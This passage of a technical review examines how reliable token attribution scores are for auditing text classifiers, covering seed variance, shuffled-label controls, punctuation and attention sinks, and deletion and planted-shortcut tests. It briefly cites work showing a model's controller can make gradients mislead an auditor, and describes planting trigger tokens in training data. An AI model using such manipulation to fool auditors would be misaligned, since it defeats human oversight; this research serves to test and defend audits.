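These are averages over the 16 combinations of model and dataset, and results for individual texts varied widely. The two BERT versions had the same top five tokens for "an infectious cultural fable with a tasty balance of family drama and frenetic comedy", but only "at" and "yarn" appeared in both lists for another positive film review.

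Integrated gradients depend only on the function that a network computes, so, apart from numerical error, two classifiers get different scores only if they compute different functions. One classifier might rely mainly on "infectious" and another on "tasty", and both would label the review positive. Zafar and colleagues mention such redundancy as a possible cause of the differences between trained classifiers. They still treat the differences as a failure of the attribution methods because the classifiers are almost "functionally equivalent", but this doesn't follow for integrated gradients.

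The right-hand column is more worrying for gradient attributions. Random output layers changed the token ranking no more than a new seed did, so much of the ranking must come from the pretrained part of the model, which both copies share. In a headline about Nokia's share price, for example, the comma and the full stop ranked first and second with both the trained classifier and the random output layers.

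Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) came to a more favourable conclusion in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*. They replaced the weights of a BERT sentiment classifier with random ones, layer by layer from the top. The integrated gradients scores soon bore little resemblance to the originals, with a median similarity close to 0. Training on random labels also visibly changed the scores. However, they tested only about ten sentences.

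The difference may come from the signs of the scores. Kokhlikyan and colleagues summed the gradients for each token and kept the sign, whereas Zafar and colleagues used gradient norms, which have no sign. Adebayo and colleagues saw the same contrast in images. When they randomised the top layers of a network, the rank correlation between the old and new integrated gradients fell to about zero if they kept the signs, but much of it remained if they used absolute values. If this holds for text in general, corpus rankings based on norms or absolute values are more likely than those based on signed scores to contain patterns unrelated to the labels.

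### How many seeds are enough

*Explanation sensitivity to the randomness of large language models* compares token scores across 200 copies of CamemBERT, a French model, fine-tuned with different seeds to tell news from opinion. The scores from different seeds had a correlation of only 0.15 for one short news text and 0.39 for another. In a passage about a parliamentary motion, two of the classifiers had high scores on punctuation, conjunctions and the first words of clauses, while a third had them on nouns such as "parties" and "government". An auditor might therefore have investigated the punctuation or overlooked it, depending on which classifier they had.

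Averaging over seeds reduces this variation. If the scores from two seeds have a correlation of r, then the averages from two separate groups of k seeds have an expected correlation of about

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

With ten seeds, this gives 0.64 for the first French text and 0.87 for the second. To reach 0.9, the auditor would need about 50 seeds for the first text and 14 for the second. Adding more texts is not a substitute for adding seeds, because a classifier that scores punctuation highly in one text may do so in all of them. Kamp and colleagues found such persistent differences between seeds in their simulation.

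The variation is smaller on some tasks. Loncour and colleagues found that scores were more stable for classifiers that separated astrophysics abstracts from number theory abstracts than for those that separated French news from opinion. They suspect this is because the two sciences differ more clearly in vocabulary, though the texts in the two tasks also differed in length and language. Wu and Ong retrained their BERT classifiers and report that the scores changed only to a limited extent, and more in longer sentences.

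Other researchers have tried to make the scores more consistent. *Towards Faithful Explanations for Text Classification with Robustness Improvement* (2023) aims to make explanations more robust by changing how classifiers are trained. In its reported comparisons, this raised the overlap of the top quarter of tokens from 33–44% to 41–56%. *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (2022) presents ALTI, a method that tracks how the layers mix information from different tokens. In a comparison of ten BERT models, ALTI's scores were more similar across seeds than those of gradient methods.

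Scoring whole sentences also helps. In *More Than Words* (Zafar, Schmidt and colleagues, 2021), sentence scores for film reviews agreed better across seeds than token scores did. They also distinguished better between trained and untrained classifiers, which had no top sentence in common in almost half of the reviews. SHAP relies on random sampling, so its scores vary between runs on the same classifier, but sentence scores varied less than token scores. However, an auditor can't tell from a sentence score whether the classifier relied on a rating or on the full stop after it.

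Consistency alone is weak evidence that scores are faithful. Wu and Ong compared the scores of the same words in four sentiment datasets and found strong correlations for every method they tried, including the attention-based method whose word ranking had been little better than random.

### Small changes in wording

Rewording a text can also change the scores even when the predicted label stays the same. In *Estimating the Adversarial Robustness of Attributions in Text with Transformers*, Ivankay, Rigotti and colleagues (2022) changed "press the delete key" to "hit the delete key". The classifier's probability for "negative" fell only from 0.99 to 0.95, but the correlation between the old and new scores was −0.05. With so few tokens, a large change in one or two scores is enough to eliminate the correlation.

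The effect also occurs in longer texts. In *Fooling Explanations in Text Classifiers* (Ivankay, Girardi and colleagues, 2022), replacing three words in a news item about an air base in Romania reduced the correlation between the integrated gradients for the original and reworded texts to −0.07, although the classifier still gave the correct label, "world", a probability of 0.97. In a film review, changing "excitement" to "arousal" and "power" to "wattage" reduced the correlation to 0.18.

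The researchers looked for the replacements that would change the scores most, so these examples show unfavourable cases, and ordinary rewording may have much less effect. Some of the change may also be legitimate, since a classifier can reach the same label from different evidence when the words change. For an auditor, the results are mainly a reason not to draw conclusions from the scores of a single text. In a ranking over thousands of texts, changes that depend on the wording of individual sentences should partly cancel out.

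The experiments so far used models that nobody had altered to deceive an auditor. However, *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable* (Wang, Tuyls and colleagues, 2020) shows that someone who controls a model can make its gradients misleading while barely changing its predictions.

### Subtracting a random-label ranking

An auditor can measure the biases of a particular method and model by repeating the audit with shuffled labels:

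1. Train the classifier on the real labels, score the tokens in held-out texts and combine the scores into a corpus ranking.
2. Shuffle the training labels. This keeps the number of texts per class the same but removes any systematic connection between texts and labels.
3. Train the classifier again from the same pretrained model, with the same settings, and check that its accuracy on held-out texts is close to chance.
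4. Score the same held-out texts and combine the scores by the same rule.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with new shuffles and seeds, then subtract each token's average control score from its score with the real labels.

The scores need a common scale before the subtraction, because a classifier at chance may have an almost constant output, which would make all its scores small. The auditor can divide each token's total by the sum of all absolute scores in the corpus to get the token's share of the attribution.

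Suppose that full stops receive 12% of the attribution in film reviews and ratings such as "7/10" receive 5%. With shuffled labels, full stops receive 11% and ratings 0.5%. Full stops lead the original ranking, but subtracting the shuffled-label shares leaves them with 1 percentage point and ratings with 4.5.

The shuffled runs also show whether a difference is larger than chance would produce. If chance alone is at work, the probability that a token's share is higher with the real labels than in all of 19 shuffled runs is 1 in 20. But a corpus contains thousands of different tokens, so many would pass this test by chance. A stricter test compares each token's difference with the largest difference for any token in each shuffled run.

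Each shuffled ranking should average over as many seeds as the real one. With ten seeds, 19 shuffles and the real labels take 200 training runs. Kamp and colleagues fine-tuned BERT in two minutes per run on the artificial texts and six on the natural ones, so 200 runs would take about 7 to 20 hours on one graphics card. An auditor who only wants to know whether full stops rank first even when the labels are shuffled can start with a single shuffle.

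None of these studies measured how much the subtraction improves an audit. It will probably introduce errors, because it assumes that a bias adds the same amount to a token's score whether or not the text contains real evidence. In the experiment with "John", nearly all the relevance went to the name, leaving little for the first and last words. Subtracting a control ranking would push those words below zero, so a negative result doesn't mean that a token counts against a label.

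The amount of training also affects the random-label test. Adebayo and colleagues' networks memorised their random labels, and a text classifier that does the same may rely on rare words that identify individual training texts. If training stops earlier, the classifier's output may depend on hardly anything in the text. The auditor should therefore keep the original training schedule and report the accuracy on the shuffled training labels.

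If a token scores well above its control score, its score depends on the real labels. The token itself may still not be discriminative, because a model can gather information from other words at a token such as a full stop. If a token scores just as high with shuffled labels, its rank is not evidence of a difference between the classes. Haimes and colleagues could have checked the full stops in their benchmark audit by randomly reassigning the labels "old" and "new" and retraining the classifier.

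## Why attribution lands on punctuation

Full stops at the top of an attribution ranking have four likely explanations. The classes may differ in their punctuation. The model may use punctuation marks to store information about the words before them. The marks may be attention sinks, which receive much attention although they carry little content. Or the auditor may have computed the gradient of an unsuitable quantity. Only the first would be a finding about the data, and more than one may apply to the same audit.

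### Punctuation that differs between the classes

Detectors of machine-written text show how strongly a classifier can depend on punctuation. Chen, Kang and colleagues (2023), in *Token Prediction as Implicit Classification to Identify LLM-Generated Text*, fine-tuned the language model T5 to name the source of a passage. Their data contained about 340,000 passages written by people and four language models. They then removed punctuation from the test passages, without retraining the detector, and measured how well it still separated each source from the others (AUC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect):

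| Source | Original text | No punctuation | No full stops | No commas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.965 | 0.775 | 0.918 | 0.946 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.989 | 0.590 | 0.877 | 0.954 |
| PaLM | 0.984 | 0.679 | 0.886 | 0.931 |
| LLaMA | 0.989 | 0.974 | 0.993 | 0.993 |
| GPT-2 | 0.995 | 0.942 | 0.986 | 0.991 |

Removing any one of six other marks, such as question marks or colons, changed these values by at most 0.006. For GPT-3.5, removing full stops lowered the value by 0.11 and removing commas lowered it by 0.04, but removing all punctuation lowered it by 0.40. The detector can probably use one mark in place of another, so deleting them one kind at a time understates how much it depends on punctuation as a whole.

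The detector does not seem to rely on how often each source uses full stops and commas, because Chen and colleagues found similar frequencies for most punctuation marks. The exceptions were asterisks, which PaLM used more often, and quotation marks, which were missing from the GPT-2 passages, but removing either hardly affected the detector. Chen and colleagues think that it relies on sentence structure, which is lost when punctuation is removed. They support this with integrated gradients for five passages, in which words also score highly. Five passages are not much evidence, and the detector was not trained on unpunctuated text, so unfamiliarity may account for part of the drop in performance. Retraining it on unpunctuated passages would show how much it depends on punctuation.

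The detector shows that a classifier can rely on punctuation even when the classes use it equally often. Two sources can use the same number of commas but put them in different places. Such habits are legitimate evidence of who wrote a text when the task is detection, but in a sentiment dataset they would more likely be an artifact.

### Full stops and the number of answers

In the TruthfulQA audit, a difference in the number of answer options between original and new entries could explain the high scores on full stops, because each option adds a full stop. This is an untested inference. The entries in the published examples have four to six options. If 60% of the original entries but only 40% of the new ones had five or more options, a classifier could reach 60% accuracy just by checking for at least five full stops.

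Haimes and colleagues advise matching the number of options, which suggests that early versions of the new set had a different number than the original.

BERT seems to record the length of a text at its full stops. Mohebbi, Modarressi and Pilehvar (2021), in *Exploring the Role of BERT Token Representations to Explain Sentence Probing Results*, trained a small model to estimate the number of words in a sentence from BERT's hidden states, the lists of numbers that each layer computes for the tokens. The rounded estimate was correct for 91% of sentences with hidden states from the first layer, but only 44% with those from the last. Gradient-based scores showed that in the upper layers the estimate depended mainly on full stops and on the separator, a marker that BERT places at the end of a text. Full stops and separators still held some information about their position in those layers, while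 other frequent tokens, such as "the" and "and", had lost theirs.

This BERT model was not fine-tuned, and the sentences were not quiz questions. Still, a classifier that uses an entry's length or number of options could get that information from the full stops. If this happened in the TruthfulQA audit, the scores should drop once both sets have the same numbers of options.

### Summaries stored at punctuation marks

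A full stop or comma can also matter because the model uses it to store a summary of the preceding clause. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (Tigges, Hollinsworth et al., 2023) reports such summaries in the GPT-2 and Pythia families of text generators. In one experiment, the researchers gave Pythia short stories, such as one in which John loves parties, Mark hates them, and both are invited to a gala. Each story ended with a phrase such as "John feels very". The researchers used the difference between the two words' logits to measure how strongly the model preferred "excited" to "nervous" as the next word.

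They then used activation patching, which involves running a model on two versions of a text that differ in a few key words, such as "loves" and "hates", copying the internal values at chosen positions from one run into the other, and recording how the output changes. Copying the values for the whole phrases about parties, including the commas after them, reduced the preference by 75%. Copying only the words before the commas reduced it by 38%, and copying only the two commas reduced it by 37%, so the commas mattered about as much as the words that expressed the feeling.

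Tigges and colleagues kept the attention weights fixed in this experiment because the model could otherwise have shifted attention away from the altered commas. The result shows that the commas held the information and that the model used it, but not that the model would fail without commas.

Information stored at full stops mattered more when more text followed it. The team inserted irrelevant text after each phrase in stories where full stops ended the phrases. Without this text, changing the full stops had 0.29 times the effect of changing the phrases. The ratio rose to 0.63 with 10 irrelevant tokens, 0.92 with 18 and 1.15 with 22.

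The team also tested Pythia on real film reviews that contained at least one comma and that it had classified correctly. They found a direction in the hidden states that separates positive from negative sentiment, and erased the component along it. Erasing it at every token lowered accuracy from 100% to 62%. Erasing it only at commas lowered accuracy to 82%, nearly half of the full loss. Erasing random directions changed accuracy by less than one percentage point.

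Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Microscope*, looked for stored information by training a model to reconstruct the preceding text from the hidden states of a single token. This worked best when that token was a determiner, preposition or punctuation mark, and worst when it was a noun or adjective.

They also deleted all punctuation from the inputs of four language models. Accuracy fell by 0.7 to 1.4 percentage points on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, and by 2.9 to 5.1 points on BABILong, where the relevant facts are scattered through long, distracting texts. Deleting common function words lowered accuracy more in seven of eight cases, with losses of 3.0 to 8.6 points. The larger losses on long texts fit the idea that models store information at punctuation marks, but text without punctuation is also harder to parse, and the deletions can't separate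 these causes.

### Differences between models

Models vary widely in how much they depend on this kind of storage. In *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models*, Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-2, a DeepSeek model and a Gemma model to answer "true", "false" or "unknown" to questions about short lists of facts and rules. One prompt includes the fact that Harry is tall and the rule that tall people are round, followed by the question of whether Harry is round.

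The team set hidden states to zero, one layer at a time. Full stops and question marks counted as necessary at a layer if zeroing their states made accuracy collapse, and as sufficient if accuracy stayed high after zeroing the states of all other tokens. They were both necessary and sufficient in five of GPT-2's 12 layers and one of DeepSeek's 24. In Gemma, they were sufficient in three layers but never both necessary and sufficient in the same layer.

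In GPT-2's last five layers, the question mark alone was sufficient. This may reflect its position more than the fact that it is punctuation, because it is the last token in the example prompt and such models normally make their prediction at the last token. Full stops are a better test of whether punctuation stores information. They were necessary but not sufficient in GPT-2's first five layers.

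In another experiment, Chauhan and colleagues copied the hidden state of the first full stop from one prompt into another, then asked about the fact before that full stop in the first prompt. When they copied it at layer 4, DeepSeek gave the answer that matched the copied full stop about 60% of the time, compared with about 20% at other layers. Copying also had the most effect on GPT-2 at layer 4, but it had almost no effect on Gemma. The team suspects that the models' different context lengths or Gemma's training method may explain the difference. The team tested necessity and sufficiency only for punctuation, so nouns or verbs may be just as necessary.

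BERT may rely less on these summaries than text generators do, because its start marker already collects information for the classifier. Tigges and colleagues compare the summaries at commas to that marker. If summaries cause high scores on full stops, the full stop after a sentence with strong evidence, such as "7/10" in a film review, should score higher than the others in the same text.

### Attention sinks

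The usual explanation for attention sinks starts with the way an attention head converts its match scores qᵢ into weights:

aᵢ = exp(qᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(qⱼ)

An attention head's weights always add up to 1, even when no token is relevant. A head that links objects to their verbs has no object to link when it processes "the", but it still has to put its weight somewhere. Models learn to put it on tokens where it does little harm.

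*Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys more than 200 studies of attention sinks. In BERT, the main sinks are the start marker and the separator. In LLaMA and other widely used text generators, the first token often receives the most attention in 98% of heads, and full stops and line breaks can also act as sinks.

Full stops also attract attention in BERT. In *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) examined its attention weights on 1,000 Wikipedia excerpts. In layers 6 to 10, more than half of all attention went to the separator, which made up only two of the roughly 128 tokens in an input. In the deepest layers, many heads favoured full stops and commas. Clark and colleagues suggest that the model treats these tokens differently because the separator is in every input, and full stops and commas are the most common tokens after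 "the".

*Attention Sinks in Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* (2026) also links sinks to frequency. In the translation model it studies, punctuation marks receive attention in proportion to how often they occur in the training data. But frequency probably does not explain every sink. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) finds that sinks still occur in models that lack one or another of the components that produce them in GPT-2, and concludes that they arise in different ways in different architectures.

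### High attention with little influence

Since a head's output is a weighted sum, the size of token i's contribution is

aᵢ × ‖uᵢ‖,

where ‖uᵢ‖ is the length of uᵢ, the vector that the head computes from the token's hidden state. A full stop with a weight of 0.5 and a vector of length 1 contributes 0.5. A word with a weight of 0.1 and a vector of length 8 contributes 0.8, although it receives only a fifth as much attention.

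In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) measured both the attention weights in BERT and the lengths of the vectors they multiply. Full stops and commas received large weights but generally contributed little, because their vectors tended to be shorter when their weights were larger (rank correlation −0.25). This tendency was much stronger for the separator token (−0.69). Common words in general had shorter vectors than rare ones. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) describes a similar pattern for the first tokens in text generators.

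Sinks are therefore most likely to distort audits that use attention weights as scores. They are a less obvious explanation for high integrated gradients, such as those in the TruthfulQA audit, because a token that contributes little should have little effect on the output. Clark and colleagues found that from layer 5 onwards, small changes in attention to the separator barely affected BERT's predictions, but they describe this result only for the separator, not for full stops.

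However, a sink can affect the output indirectly by drawing attention away from other tokens. Suppose a full stop takes 0.8 of a head's attention and two words take 0.1 each. If the baseline that replaces the full stop attracts no attention, each word's share rises to 0.5. Integrated gradients would credit the full stop with some of the resulting change in the output. The test by Clark and colleagues would miss this indirect effect because they measured the effect of each weight separately.

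None of these studies tested this mechanism in a fine-tuned classifier. An auditor could test it by computing gradient times input twice, once normally and once with the attention weights held constant, as Ali and colleagues propose. If full stops score high only because they redirect attention, their scores should drop in the second version.

Sinks should also depend little on the labels. *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT* (2019) found that fine-tuning increased attention to some task-relevant words, such as negations, but that these words still received negligible attention compared with the markers. It therefore concludes that the markers receive heavy attention mainly because of pretraining. If the same is true of punctuation, sinks could explain why full stops and commas sometimes keep high scores when the classifier's output layers are random.

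### The quantity behind the gradient

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) showed in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* that the choice of quantity to differentiate can determine which tokens score high. They studied training-data attribution, which is used to identify the training documents behind a model's answer. They fine-tuned a Qwen model on invented facts so that they would know in advance which documents the methods should identify.

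Methods for this task usually use the gradient of the cross-entropy loss, −log p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct next token. Yu and colleagues compare it with the negative log-odds:

gradient of −log p = (1 − p) × gradient of −log( p / (1 − p) )

Cross-entropy scales each token's log-odds gradient by 1 − p, where p is the probability the model assigns to that token, so confidently predicted tokens contribute very little. A token with p = 0.99 keeps 1% of its log-odds gradient, while a token with p = 0.5 keeps half. This is a problem when the confidently predicted token is the one that states the fact.

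Some documents taught the model to send items to one of two queues, depending on a single property. In one such document, cross-entropy gave the highest scores to the names of the items, which were irrelevant, and the document ranked 1,499th out of 1,500 for a question it answered. With log-odds, the highest scores went to the words naming the correct queue, and the document rose to 12th.

Changing the loss from cross-entropy to log-odds was not always enough. In one experiment, it raised the share of relevant documents found from 1% to 35%. Keeping only the ten highest-scored tokens in each document raised the share to 30% with cross-entropy and to 100% with log-odds. Log-odds also helped on an existing benchmark of factual knowledge. Yu and colleagues removed the highest-ranked documents and retrained the model to see how much its accuracy depended on them. For one method, the drop in accuracy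 grew from 8% with cross-entropy to 40% with log-odds.

The irrelevant tokens in this study were names, not punctuation marks, and the result applies only partly to classifiers. A text generator predicts each token of a document with its own probability p, so the factor 1 − p can change how the tokens rank. A classifier makes one prediction per text, so the factor is the same for all tokens. This shared factor, like the choice between logits and probabilities, can change the ranking for integrated gradients but not for plain gradients.

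Integrated gradients applied to −log p gives the log-odds gradient 50 times as much weight at a step where p is 0.5 as at a step where p is 0.99. The scores then mainly describe inputs partway between the baseline and the text, where the classifier is still undecided. An auditor can check whether this favours full stops by scoring the same classifier again with log-odds, which for two labels are the difference between the logits.

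### Hidden states and input tokens

Most of this evidence does not concern the scores that an auditor would see:

| Study | Models | Fine-tuned to classify? | What the team examined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | T5 | Yes | Deletions from the input, and input scores for five passages |
| Mohebbi and colleagues | BERT | No | Scores for hidden states |
| Tigges and colleagues | GPT-2, Pythia | No | Changes to hidden states |
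| Razzhigaev and colleagues | Llama, Mistral, Qwen and others | No | Information in hidden states, and deletions from the input |
| Chauhan and colleagues | GPT-2, DeepSeek, Gemma | Yes | Changes to hidden states |
| Clark and colleagues | BERT | No | Attention weights |
| Kobayashi and colleagues | BERT | No | Attention weights and vector lengths |
| Yu and colleagues | Qwen | No | Scores for tokens in training documents |

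A full stop has the same input embedding in every text, apart from its position, and information from other words reaches it only in later layers. If the full stop after "an absorbing and very funny film" comes to hold a summary of that phrase, the evidence still came from the words, so a score for the input tokens should mainly credit them. The full stop should get credit only for providing a place to store the summary, and that credit may be small if the model could have used another token. Razzhigaev and colleagues deleted all punctuation and found small losses on MMLU, which suggests that models can often store such information elsewhere.

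A full stop's hidden state can therefore be important even when the full stop itself scores low as an input token. Stored summaries could still explain the TruthfulQA scores, but a difference in the number of answers requires fewer assumptions and is easier to check.

### Equalising punctuation and retraining

An auditor can separate most of these explanations by equalising punctuation across the classes, retraining the classifier and scoring the tokens again. Matching entries is better than deleting every full stop, which would leave none to score. In the TruthfulQA audit, the team could pair each original entry with a new entry that has the same number of full stops, and set aside entries without a partner. It would then train a new classifier on the matched entries and compute the share of total attribution that falls on full stops.

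Matching makes the dataset smaller, which can itself affect the scores, so the auditor also needs a classifier trained on a random selection of the same size. Suppose full stops receive 30% of the attribution in the original audit, 29% with the random selection and 12% with the matched entries. Most of their share would then come from the difference in counts. If their share stayed near 30% after matching, the counts could not be the main cause. The classes might still differ in where full stops appear, which the auditor could check by also matching sentence lengths.

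Two more comparisons help to distinguish the remaining explanations. One is the control with shuffled labels, and the other is the switch to log-odds. The table shows what each explanation predicts for the full stops' share of the attribution:

| Explanation | Matched punctuation | Shuffled labels | Log-odds instead of −log p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts differ between the classes | Falls | Falls | Little change |
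| Stored summaries | Little change | Falls | Little change |
| Attention sinks | Little change | Little change | Little change |
| Quantity differentiated | Little change | Unclear | Falls |

These predictions follow from the proposed mechanisms but still need testing on classifiers whose use of punctuation is known. Real results will often be mixed, because a classifier can count full stops and also use them as sinks. The auditor should also train each version with several seeds.

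### What filtering hides

A quicker and more common remedy is to leave out tokens that seem meaningless. *A Primer in BERTology* (2020) notes that many studies of attention exclude BERT's special markers. Clark and colleagues excluded them when testing whether attention heads follow grammatical relations, and it made little difference for most heads. Filtering out markers is fairly safe in an audit of single texts, because every text has the same ones, so they cannot reveal the label. *Attention Sinks in Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* recommends using token identity to filter out all the sinks in its translation model, which include punctuation.

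Removing punctuation is riskier for an auditor, because the amount and placement of punctuation can differ between classes. Filtering it out would have hidden the detector's dependence on full stops and commas. If the answer-count explanation is correct, filtering would also have hidden the main difference between the two versions of TruthfulQA.

The detector's training data originally contained an even clearer clue to a passage's source. LLaMA's passages had a backslash and the letter n where the other sources had an ordinary line break. Chen and colleagues noticed this and removed such traces before training. Otherwise, the detector could have identified LLaMA by its backslashes, and an auditor who filtered out everything except words might have missed this.

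Filtering out punctuation can also make the remaining tokens look more important than they are. Suppose full stops receive 60% of the attribution and the highest-scoring word receives 2%. If the auditor removes the full stops and rescales the other scores to add up to 100%, the word's share rises to 5%, although the classifier has not changed.

A safer way to keep the ranking readable is to list punctuation marks separately, with their frequency in each class next to their scores. The auditor can then disregard a mark if it is equally common in both classes, appears in similar positions and scores just as high with shuffled labels.

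## Tests by deleting tokens and by planting shortcuts

No true list exists of the tokens that an ordinary classifier depends on, so researchers test attribution scores in two other ways. Some delete the highest-scored tokens and measure how much the output changes. Others plant a shortcut in the training data so that they know which tokens should score highest.

### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

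Most deletion tests use two measures from a benchmark that DeYoung and colleagues published in 2020. Let r be the tokens that an attribution method scores highest in a text x, and let p be the probability of the label that the classifier predicted for the full text:

comprehensiveness = p(x) − p(x without r)

sufficiency = p(x) − p(r alone)

If the scores are faithful, removing r should lower the probability a lot, so comprehensiveness should be high. Keeping only r should hardly lower it, so sufficiency should be low, even though the name suggests that higher is better. The label stays fixed throughout, as *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) explains, so if a deletion turns a prediction from positive to negative, p is still the probability of "positive".

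The two toy classifiers from earlier show how the measures can disagree. One outputs 1 if either of two words is present, the other only if both are, and the text contains both words:

| Classifier | Selected tokens | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either word | One word | 0 | 0 |
| Either word | Both words | 1 | 0 |
| Both words | One word | 1 | 1 |
| Both words | Both words | 1 | 0 |

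An auditor needs both comprehensiveness and sufficiency scores. When a review states its rating twice, selecting one mention can give a comprehensiveness of 0 but perfect sufficiency. If the rating is split into "7" and "/10", selecting one half gives perfect comprehensiveness but the worst possible sufficiency.

Comprehensiveness also favours methods that work by deletion. When computed for a single token, it equals the score that token gets from a method that deletes one token at a time, so no other method can do better on this measure.

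Published values are hard to compare because papers use the same names for different calculations. *Hybrid Attribution Priors for Explainable and Robust Model Training* (2025) divides the drop in probability by the original probability, so a fall from 0.9 to 0.6 counts as 0.33 instead of 0.30. Kamp and colleagues swap comprehensiveness and sufficiency in their verbal description, although their formula for sufficiency is the usual one. They also point out that few studies have tried these measures on classifiers that perform poorly. If a classifier's output stays near 0.5 whichever tokens the tester deletes, comprehensiveness is near 0 for every selection and doesn't help distinguish good attribution methods from bad ones.

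### Broken sentences and unequal deletions

Deleting "never" from "The film is never boring" leaves a normal sentence with the opposite meaning, but deleting "boring" leaves the fragment "The film is never". If the predicted probability drops, part of the drop may be due to the unnatural text rather than the loss of the word. Sufficiency tests have this problem to a greater degree because they require predictions for a few isolated tokens.

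Deletion tests are still common. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) uses one to compare attribution methods on six language models. Zhao and Shan (2024) try to make the deletions gentler by treating each token's score sᵢ as a probability. To test sufficiency, they keep token i with probability sᵢ and otherwise replace its embedding with zeros. To test comprehensiveness, they remove it with probability sᵢ. In both tests, they measure how much the model's output distribution changes.

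Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found a flaw in this procedure. A method that assigns higher scores overall keeps more of the text in the sufficiency test, and a model that sees more of the text will usually give an output closer to the original. On IMDB reviews with a Llama model, random scores kept 80 words on average, while integrated gradients kept 18. The random scores got 0.132 for sufficiency (higher is better in this version), while the six established methods got between 0.032 and 0.089.

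To correct for this, Huang and Chan raise all of a method's scores to a power α, chosen so that their average equals a target π:

(1/n) Σᵢ sᵢ^α = π

For example, the scores 0.64, 0.36, 0.16 and 0.04 average 0.3. With α = 0.5 they become 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, which average 0.5. The order of the tokens stays the same, but every method now keeps the same expected share of the text. Huang and Chan repeat the test for values of π from 0.05 to 0.95 and take the area under the resulting curve.

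After the correction, random scores had the worst average sufficiency over five datasets in both models tested (Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B). For comprehensiveness, they still matched or beat three of the eight other methods in each model. On SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews, they beat all seven established methods in both models, though by tiny margins in one.

That is a poor result for sentiment classification, which most audits in the literature use as their example. Huang and Chan note that the methods beat random scores only when more than half of the text was involved. They can't tell whether the models needed the surrounding words to do the task or whether the methods put the top tokens in the wrong order. An auditor can learn little from a comprehensiveness figure without the corresponding figure for random tokens.

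### Retraining after each removal

One way to avoid unfamiliar inputs is to train a new classifier on texts with the same tokens missing. If the removed tokens carried most of the information about the label, even the new classifier should do badly.

*Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* (Madsen, Meade and colleagues, 2021) adapted this idea from image research. It replaced tokens with [MASK] instead of deleting them, to keep the text the same length, and compared each method with random masking. The simple version fails when a text contains redundant evidence. In "The movie is great. I really liked it", the classifier might use only "great", so a faithful method would give "great" a high score and "liked" a low one. After "great" is masked, the new classifier learns to use "liked" and does just as well, so the method looks unfaithful.

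Madsen and colleagues therefore recompute the scores at every step:

1. Train the classifier and score all tokens.
2. Mask the 10% of tokens with the highest scores.
3. Train a new classifier on the masked texts and score the remaining tokens.
4. Mask another 10%, and continue until no tokens are left.

They plot performance against the share of masked tokens, then divide the area between the random curve and the method's curve by the area between the random curve and a horizontal line at the performance on fully masked texts. Suppose accuracy is 90% on full texts and 50% on fully masked ones. With half of the tokens masked, it is 80% for random masking and 60% for the method. If the curves are straight between these points, the score is 40%. A score of 0% means the method did no better than random masking, and a negative score means it did worse.

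The team tested RoBERTa and an LSTM, an older type of network that reads a text word by word. This table gives the results in per cent, with RoBERTa first and the LSTM second:

| Dataset | Gradient norm | Gradient times input | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 25.4 / 3.1 | 16.9 / 28.4 | 35.1 / 32.5 |
| Film review sentences (SST) | 26.1 / 7.6 | 18.6 / 28.0 | 32.9 / 37.8 |
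| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | 50.7 / 18.7 | 41.0 / −10.7 | 56.7 / −13.9 |
| Hospital notes (diabetes) | 57.9 / 57.4 | 53.4 / 33.7 | 26.1 / 11.4 |
| Artificial stories (bAbI-3) | 34.0 / 73.0 | 22.4 / 53.9 | −27.9 / 25.9 |

No method did best on every task and model. On sentence pairs, integrated gradients ranked first for RoBERTa but below random masking for the LSTM. On the artificial stories, they did worse than random masking for RoBERTa, although they take about 50 times as much computation as a plain gradient. Madsen and colleagues conclude that practitioners have to measure faithfulness for their own task and model.

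Performance tended to fall most when the first 10% or 20% of tokens were deleted, which suggests that the methods rank the most important tokens better than the rest. This is encouraging for auditors, who mostly read the top of the ranking.

Masking can reveal the label. If a method finds that "bad" is strong evidence for negative reviews, the next step masks "bad" in those reviews but often leaves it in positive ones. The new classifier can then learn that a visible "bad" means a positive review. Madsen and colleagues argue that this leak can only make a method look less faithful than it is.

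Retraining also means that the test measures about 50 new classifiers for each method (ten masking levels with five seeds each) instead of the one the auditor set out to inspect. This matters more for auditing a classifier already in use than for comparing two datasets. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) follows the same steps without retraining. It fine-tunes one classifier with random masking beforehand and checks at each step that the masked texts still resemble the training data.

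### Planted tokens with known importance

Deletion tests can rank methods, but they don't establish which tokens should have come first. Bastings and colleagues addressed this by adding artificial tokens to real datasets. They used SST-2, with about 20 tokens per text, IMDB reviews about ten times as long, and Wikipedia comments of varying length, 9% of which were toxic. They planted three types of shortcut:

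- **Single token:** one new token marks label 0 and another marks label 1.
- **Token in context:** the same two tokens reveal the label only if a third new token is also in the text.
- **Ordered pair:** both tokens are present, and whichever comes first gives the label.

To make a training example, the team took a real text, inserted the tokens at random positions and set the label by the shortcut regardless of the text's content, so a glowing review could be labeled negative. These examples made each training set 20% larger. For shortcuts with several tokens, the team also inserted just one of the tokens into some ordinary texts without changing their labels, so that the token alone would not indicate the label.

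To show that the classifiers used the shortcut, the team built test sets in which every text contained one. Classifiers trained on the modified data labelled at least 99.7% of these texts correctly, while classifiers trained on the original data got 50%. The rest of the text was therefore no help, so the classifiers trained on the modified data must have relied on the planted tokens. The planted training examples lowered accuracy on ordinary test texts by at most 0.6 percentage points.

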